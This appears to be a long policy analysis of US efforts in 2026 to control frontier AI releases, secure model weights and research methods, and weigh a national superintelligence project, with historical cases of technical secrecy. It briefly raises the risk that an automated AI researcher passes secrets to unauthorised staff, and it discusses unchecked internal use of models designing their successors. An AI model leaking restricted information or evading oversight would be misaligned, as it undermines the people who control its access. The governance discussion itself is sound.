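The executive order of 2 June sets out a more regular procedure, which companies may choose to join. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for these steps:

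1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether it crosses a threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
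4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not fix how long the trusted partners have the model before the public gets it.

The main purpose is to give defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a bank or power company that gets it first can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that early review could reveal dangers sooner, but that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models and software flaws would also attract hackers.

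The order explicitly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Another article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme through the order, because he cited no statute that would support one.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to write the framework for carrying out the order. The White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose what they had written. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. TechRadar quotes the White House's explanation that just because things are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

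On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority the government was relying on. It sued four agencies on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy, 2026). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. The pages revealed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

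On 30 October the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the list includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

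The government cited the exemption for classified information as one reason for withholding that document. This is hard to reconcile with the August account, which described the framework as unclassified, unless parts of it were classified all along or officials classified it later.

In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

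### Whether the voluntary scheme works as a licence

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". His main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly on 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic received its letter. At the government's request, the company instead gave it only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

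Conner thinks OpenAI must have had Anthropic's experience in mind. A company that knows the government can take its product off the market in an evening has good reason to agree to whatever the government asks. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the order a de facto licensing system and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

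The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence for Conner's view, since OpenAI held back a finished product until the government was satisfied. But his suggestion that the administration was punishing companies for not complying goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before the launch, and it could not have refused the framework, which did not yet exist. This would hardly reassure other companies, because Anthropic's cooperation with the government did not protect it.

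In some ways the arrangement is worse for companies than formal licensing, because a licensing law would normally set a standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. A company could release a model against the government's wishes and fight any order in court, but the case might last longer than the model's lead over its competitors.

Conner accepts that the government may need to stop a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the order, because any workable mandatory system would need a government test for when a model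 has become dangerous.

### Secret criteria, accountability and allies

The government has a reasonable case for keeping its tests secret. The White House argues that they could contain classified information. If the tests were public, developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which weaknesses worry US agencies most. These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the threshold. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules for taking part, the legal basis or how officials choose trusted partners.

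Secret tests also make mistakes harder to find. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA helps to write the test and its director then decides which models have crossed the threshold. The director could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and no outside expert could notice. The memo proposes that the tests be run by federally funded research centres, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. The NSA director would still make the final decision, and the government would publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

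Being a trusted partner is valuable because it gives a company the best model before its competitors can buy it. Conner imagines a president giving early access to his own party's national committee before an election and denying it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard for outsiders to tell. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) makes the more immediate complaint that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out.

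The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre could act as a check on the NSA, but it is small and has lost some of its independence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress its findings.

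Foreign governments have even less say. RUSI, a British defence think tank, contrasts the US order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials examine models but sets out their powers in a published law. Allies learned from the June letter that they could lose a leading model overnight. RUSI expects this to push them towards building their own models or using open ones, many of which are Chinese. A control meant to protect the American lead could therefore drive customers away from American companies and help their Chinese competitors.

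### Models that a developer keeps for itself

Suppose the company with the tenfold training method builds a model that is extremely good at AI research. It keeps the model unreleased and runs thousands of copies in its own data centre to design the next one. An intelligence explosion would probably begin this way, and neither of the 2026 measures would stop it.

Under Executive Order 14409, a company may, but need not, request a review while its model is still in development. The government's 30 days of access are scheduled before a release to partners, so they have no set start date if the company plans no release. The tests measure cyber capabilities, not skill at AI research. A model that is good at one will often be good at the other, since both depend heavily on programming, but officials can only test models they know about.

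The letter of 12 June did affect work inside Anthropic, because it covered the company's foreign employees. If it had lasted, some of the company's researchers could not have used its best models, but their American colleagues could have carried on. Which people are allowed to help also matters less as AI systems do more of the research themselves. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks.

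Controls on foreign access could still matter in a race because they make it harder for a rival to use an American model for its own AI research or to distill it. They would do less against a rival that already had good models, and they would not stop a spy from stealing the weights.

Release controls could encourage companies to withhold more of their models. If releasing a model brings delays and the risk of a sudden ban, while internal use brings neither, a developer has more reason to use its best model for research and sell a weaker one. Companies' need for revenue to pay for their chips limits this effect.

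The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is the nearest thing to a check on internal use. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the accord calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee, but creates no enforceable requirements. The newest details come from a meeting between officials and companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The meeting also covered AI discoveries that affect encryption.

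Those controls are meant to catch models that break into computer systems or otherwise behave unexpectedly. A model that speeds up AI research as instructed would not trigger them. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, and none of the agreed milestones requires them to tell the government how much of their research is done by AI systems. To control internal use, the government would need to require companies to report it or place its own staff inside them.

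## Moving AI development into a secured or state-run project

Government staff inside an AI company could report on its research, vet employees, test the company's defences and decide who may see its most valuable work. A government could increase its control in stages. A company might begin by limiting secrets to the people who need them. Officials could then require security clearances (government approval to handle secrets), move research onto computers with no internet connection, and limit what foreign staff may see. In the most extreme case, the state would merge the leading companies' research into a single project and run it.

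### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. The scale has five levels. Each level is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one before, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
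|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, encrypted weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
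| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Security levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how hard a state is expected to try to steal the weights. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 should stop. These states reserve their greatest efforts for a few targets, and a model about to set off an intelligence explosion would probably be one of them.

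The limit on how fast data can leave works because the weights of a leading model are so large. Suppose they take up two terabytes, and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. A thief would need

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts argued over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate use.

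They generally disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 would keep out every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself concluded that level 5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably need help from national security agencies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

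### How secure the leading companies are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah. If the rating is right, both companies can keep out most criminals but remain exposed to a capable state, and perhaps to their own employees.

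Other evidence supports the rating. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic admitted in August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and it did not believe any leading developer had yet reached the level required. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

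OpenAI has been tightening its security since 2024. Under a policy it calls "tenting", staff working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the same "tent" before discussing the project in shared office space. By mid-2025 OpenAI also kept much of its technology on offline computers and had put fingerprint locks on some rooms, according to Babel, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a Financial Times report.

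A criminal case in October 2026 involves a much simpler method of spying. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room he had no permission to use. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company thinks it had been there for about two days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Investigators say they linked the engineer to a second device found in a bag.

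These are allegations, and the complaint does not explain what the engineer meant to do with any recordings or show whether a foreign state was involved. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, as The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports. But a recorder in a meeting room would pick up research plans and methods, which a company can lose even if its weights are secure.

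### Protecting what researchers know

A written description of a training method might take up ten kilobytes, which would take a hundredth of a second to send under the one-megabyte-per-second limit. An employee can also memorize it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to this kind of knowledge. It lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and the experts consulted for it worried most about people, including employees who reveal information in casual conversation or at conferences.

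Methods are worth stealing because they substitute for chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the tenfold training method from the earlier example would be worth

$$8 \times \log_2 10 \approx 27\ \text{months}$$

of ordinary progress in algorithms.

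The main defence is to divide research into compartments, so that no single spy can learn everything. At level 4 a company would also restrict foreign travel, require staff to report their relationships, review what they post online and screen them as they leave. At level 5 staff would need clearances, could not work from home and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

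Rules like these would slow research, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some experts favoured strong security and others stressed the harm to research, but neither group generally disputed the other's point. Nearly all of them were security specialists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one of the 20 workshop participants as an expert in AI research, so the participants' judgement of the harm to research deserves less weight than their judgement of the threats.

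Compartments would also hinder automated research. An AI system that designs its own successor is most useful if it can read all of a company's code and results, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a system might pass secrets to staff not authorized to see them. At level 4 they would ban AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. If AI systems did most of the research, travel bans and clearances would hinder it less because fewer people would be involved, but restrictions on what the AI systems could read would hinder it more.

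In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that security is worth the slowdown it causes, because it is better for American companies to keep their lead while working at 90% of their speed than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. A company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors, so he treats security as a problem that companies can't solve individually.

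Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how much security slows research. Suppose a rival that steals nothing improves its methods at 70% of the current American pace. If security slows American research to 90% of its current pace, the American lead keeps growing. At 70% the lead stops growing, and below that the rival catches up without spying. Aschenbrenner's 10% loss is an illustration, and months of waiting for clearances followed by life on a guarded site could easily slow research by more.

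Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the isolated buildings and vetted staff of level 5 to take years to prepare, so a government that waits for clear signs of a takeoff would probably start too late. Aschenbrenner writes that it would then have to choose between pressing ahead, which would let a rival steal the results, and pausing to build defences, which might lose it the lead. His worst case is the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, because the thief could start its own.

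### Foreign staff and travel

Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the people who now develop AI, because US rules normally reserve clearances for citizens. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, traced the education of researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from China will have become US citizens since, but a strict citizenship rule would still remove a large part of the workforce.

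Those researchers might then work for a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his US clearance in 1950 during the anti-communist investigations. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, relied heavily on scientists who had fled Europe, although its staff also included spies. Vetting people individually loses less talent than excluding them by nationality, but it takes longer and will miss some spies.

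China appears to be restricting its AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that US officials would detain them. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports.

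Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and they describe official advice and one company's practice, which may not apply to the whole industry. But they suggest that a state can impose one of the most intrusive level 5 measures while AI companies remain privately owned.

### Proposals for a national project

Aschenbrenner predicts in his 2024 chapter *IV. The Project* that the US government will be running some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The voluntary accord and testing scheme of 2026 fall far short of such a project.

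He argues that security alone is sufficient reason, because only the state can imprison people for leaks, vet staff intensively and defend data centres physically. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. This is one person's guess, although RAND also expects level 5 to need the state's help.

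In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. The program resembled a procurement plan, in which the government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest priority rating. The recommendation did not call for secrecy, so it would have increased spending on AI development without making the results harder to steal.

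*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. The brothers concluded that neither the AI companies nor their data centres were secure enough to host a superintelligence project. They described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more, and warned that many essential components come from China. Many of their sources are anonymous, which makes particular claims hard to check. If the brothers are right, moving researchers to a guarded site would not be enough, because the buildings and supply chains would also need replacing.

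A government could require strong security without merging the companies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should "be required to do a lot more". Applying the same rule to every company would address Aschenbrenner's worry about competition, since they would all bear the cost.

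Keeping the companies separate would also help outsiders check their safety work. In a classified project, only people with clearances could test the models or read the results, and an employee who revealed a danger could go to prison. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems. That access would be much harder to arrange in a classified project.

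Secrecy and safety work already conflict inside private companies. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). Aschenbrenner thinks a government project could be safer because companies in a race will skimp on safety, while a single project with a secure lead could delay a dangerous training run. This depends on the project's leaders being willing to delay, and few outsiders would know if they weren't.

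A single project would also concentrate power. Aschenbrenner considers private control the greater danger, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts the constitution, the courts and the refusal of generals to obey illegal orders to restrain a president. But that refusal only restrains a president who needs the generals, and a president whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer people to cooperate. There would also be no rival company with a comparable model, and secrecy would make abuse harder for Congress and the press to discover. Keeping several companies under one security rule would leave more obstacles to a seizure of power by either a president or a chief executive.

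Another objection is practical: AI is too widely used to isolate in the way the United States isolated its work on the bomb. No business depended on nuclear weapons in 1942, but companies now sell access to AI models over the internet, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. RAND's level 5 design makes an exception for models in commercial use, since serving customers at that level of security would take further research. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to follow once the initial danger has passed, as Boeing's work on bombers led to the 707 airliner. Until then, a project that withheld its best models would lose sales that now help to pay for chips, and public money would have to replace that revenue.

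This objection is strong against securing the whole industry, but weaker against securing only the part most relevant to an intelligence explosion. A model that a company uses only to design its successor has no customers, so it could run in an isolated data centre while the company kept selling older models. Researchers would still know the methods they had learned before the work was secured, and anyone outside could keep working from published research.

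## How long technical secrets have lasted

A government that moves AI research into secure facilities must still consider how soon its secrets will get out. A spy may steal a secret, someone else may make the same discovery, or outsiders may guess that a secret exists because researchers who used to publish have stopped. There is a well-documented case of each in the history of physics and cryptography.

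### The missing fission papers

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged his colleagues to stop publishing so that Nazi Germany would not learn from them, but many refused. Aschenbrenner's security chapter in Situational Awareness opens with Edward Teller's memory of one such argument, in which Niels Bohr insisted that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". In April 1939 a French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which helps determine whether a chain reaction is possible. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Ministry about nuclear explosives.

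American physicists began withholding papers in 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which asked authors to delay anything of military value. The arrangement was voluntary, and authors kept their original submission dates so that they would get credit later.

One of the results they withheld was Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite could be used to slow the neutrons in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite in early 1941 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks secrecy came "just in time". Some historians think secrecy mattered less, because other German scientists had noticed the impurities and the army thought purified graphite would cost too much.

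The halt in publication was also a clue that secret work was under way. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on fission. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

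Less than two years after the Americans began withholding papers, Flyorov had learned that a project probably existed, but nothing about how to build a bomb. Stalin also had warning from Soviet spies, who had obtained British reports on the bomb in 1941. Still, an AI company could alert a rival in the same way if it suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, or if its best-known researchers disappeared from conferences.

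### Spies in the Manhattan Project

One Manhattan Project security agent spent more than two years as a hotel clerk to watch suspects, and others posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators. The project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt investigation had prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017) describes the page containing this claim. Officials had accidentally left that page out when they declassified the rest of the history.

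Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. Los Alamos had made that design its priority only the previous summer, so the secret lasted less than a year. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, and for more than four years after he handed over the design, American officials overestimated how much of their lead was safe.

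The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Even with the stolen design, it had needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved it a year or two. A rival without enough chips would likewise have to wait before it could use a stolen training method.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another that decrypts it.

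James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret and acknowledged it only in 1997, but academics in the United States who did not know about it reached similar results. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman made public a close equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ had therefore kept Ellis's idea to itself for about six years and Cocks's method for less than four.

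Other secrets in the same field lasted much longer. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher found a powerful way to attack such ciphers by comparing the encrypted versions of pairs of similar messages. The NSA, which already knew the technique, asked IBM to keep it secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990, 16 years later.

Rediscovering either idea didn't require a factory, so the speed of rediscovery depended on how many capable people were working on the problem. Civilian cryptography was a tiny field in 1970. AI research now employs thousands of people at competing companies, who read the same papers and run into the same obstacles, so rediscovery should usually come faster. These cases also leave out secrets that have never been revealed, so they may understate how long secrecy can last.

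### The American cryptography dispute

The NSA did not welcome academic research on cryptography. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the main professional society for electrical engineers to warn that publishing or presenting cryptography papers might break the arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. That October, Hellman presented his students' work at a conference himself on a university lawyer's advice, because a student would have been more exposed if the government had prosecuted.

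George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. The order threatened him with prison if he discussed his invention. The university's chancellor objected publicly, newspapers took up the case, and the government lifted the order in June.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. He warned in 1979 that open research could harm national security, and a study group of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

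Voluntary review did not bind everyone who had a copy of a paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, and Xerox agreed. But outside reviewers already had copies, and one of them gave the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had privately told it of discoveries that put existing encryption at risk. It urged the operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. The agency did not name the companies or the vulnerable algorithms (Sabin 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*).

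The NSA's warning was easy to confuse with papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards. The papers' main result was a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer and is much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* confirmed that the warning concerned something else.

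Three days after the warning, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves in a joint statement. Their researchers had been testing unreleased models and had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported this to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they looked for such weaknesses to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act.

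The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research except in small teams working closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The companies appear to have continued at least some of this research. They wrote that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took as a sign that testing was still going on.

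The request resembles Inman's voluntary review, but the NSA was in a stronger position in 2026. In the 1970s it tried to restrain academics whose careers depended on publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their findings to the government themselves and have commercial reasons not to reveal what their unreleased models can do. No secrecy order against either company has become public.

Outsiders have already learned a good deal. They know that the weaknesses are real, because the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery "valid". They also know that the current US post-quantum standards are unaffected, which rules out a large area of mathematics. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. This may be a clue to where the weaknesses are, although quantum computers also threaten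 P-256, so the companies already had a reason to replace it. A foreign laboratory with a strong model now has a much better idea of where to look than it did in October.

Even small disclosures can give a secret away. The blogger thezvi describes an example in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Before Anthropic released its lattice paper, Charles Hoskinson, who said the paper had been described to him, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a string of characters that anyone can calculate from the title but that does not display it. Somebody worked out the title by the next morning.

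Some people thought Anthropic should not have held back the lattice papers. The company had shown them privately to several cryptographers in November, and rumours of a catastrophic break spread before it published them. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the secrecy for unnecessary panic. *How to Respond* (Knodel 2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait. Glazer's complaint is reasonable for a result that threatened nobody, but it does not apply to the findings the companies still withhold, since publishing those could help attackers.

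The encryption secret needs to last only until people replace the vulnerable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, but the rest of the internet will take longer. In March, Google recommended a deadline of 2029. But new encryption cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded, and the NSA warns that adversaries are storing such messages to decrypt later.

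Theft or rediscovery could end the secrecy before then. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that hackers will steal code-breaking methods from the companies that discovered them. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third might too, though the two companies have not revealed whether they found the same weakness or how far apart their discoveries were.

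### How quickly AI advances spread

The most useful figures on how fast AI advances spread compare closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

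Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, illustrates such a lag. It scored 151.6, compared with 153.5 for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. Epoch's margins of error overlap, running from about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from about 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so comparing one pair of models proves little.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train their models to pass, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's shorter figure, the true lag is closer to eight months.

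The size of a follower's lag also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. The two are equal only if the follower keeps pace. If the leader has just made a breakthrough that the follower can't copy, the backward measure will stay small for a while, even though the follower may need years to catch up.

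None of these figures directly measures how long one training method stays secret. A follower can match a model's score without learning its method, by training on the model's answers or finding a different method, so the secret may last longer than the lag. The secret may also end before the follower's model comes out, if the follower knows the method but lacks the chips to use it. This is realistic for Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

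The lag also doesn't show how followers catch up. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Chinese companies benefit from distillation but also from genuine innovation, and that American companies are exposed to hacking and disloyal insiders. Better security would slow followers only to the extent that they rely on theft.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the details of the training secret. Customers could now see that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its R1 model and a paper on its training. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had probably kept some of those ideas to itself for more than a year, because reports of related work there had appeared in November 2023.

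A model that a company keeps for its own research would give rivals no such demonstration and no answers to distill, so its methods could stay secret for longer than four months unless somebody stole them. Aschenbrenner notes that trading firms keep methods secret for years, even though an employee could explain the essentials to a competitor in an hour. He also predicted in 2024 that closed models would pull far ahead of open ones within a couple of years if companies protected their secrets. By Epoch's measure, that has not happened, either because the secrets leaked or because rivals did not need them.

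### When a four-month delay matters

Suppose a rival makes every advance four months after the leader, and has enough chips to use it. Suppose also that the takeoff raises capability a thousandfold at a steady percentage rate. Both assumptions are only for illustration. If the takeoff lasts *T* months and *T* is at least four, the leader's system is more capable than the rival's by a factor of

$$1000^{4/T}$$

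once both have started and until the leader finishes. If the takeoff lasts less than four months, the leader finishes before the rival starts and is ahead by the full factor of 1,000.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's position when the rival starts | Leader's greatest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Finished three months earlier | 1,000 times |
| One year | One third of the way through | 10 times |
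| Ten years | One thirtieth of the way through | 1.26 times |

In a one-month takeoff, the secret would have to last only a few weeks. Even the plutonium bomb design stayed secret longer than that, so the leader would have little to fear from rediscovery. The danger would come from a spy already in place, who could copy the weights in the first week.

A four-month delay matters very little in a takeoff that lasts ten years. The leader would have to replace its secrets about 30 times to keep even a small advantage, while its own researchers worked under the restrictions that secrecy requires. A state that expected such a slow takeoff would gain more from having more chips or better researchers than from hiding any one method.

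The length of the lag matters most in a one-year takeoff. If the true lag is eight months, the leader's advantage is 100 times rather than 10. If spies cut the lag to two months, the advantage is about 3 times. These figures assume steady growth. In an intelligence explosion growth speeds up, so the advantage would be smaller at first and larger near the end, and a theft in the last few months would reduce it the most.

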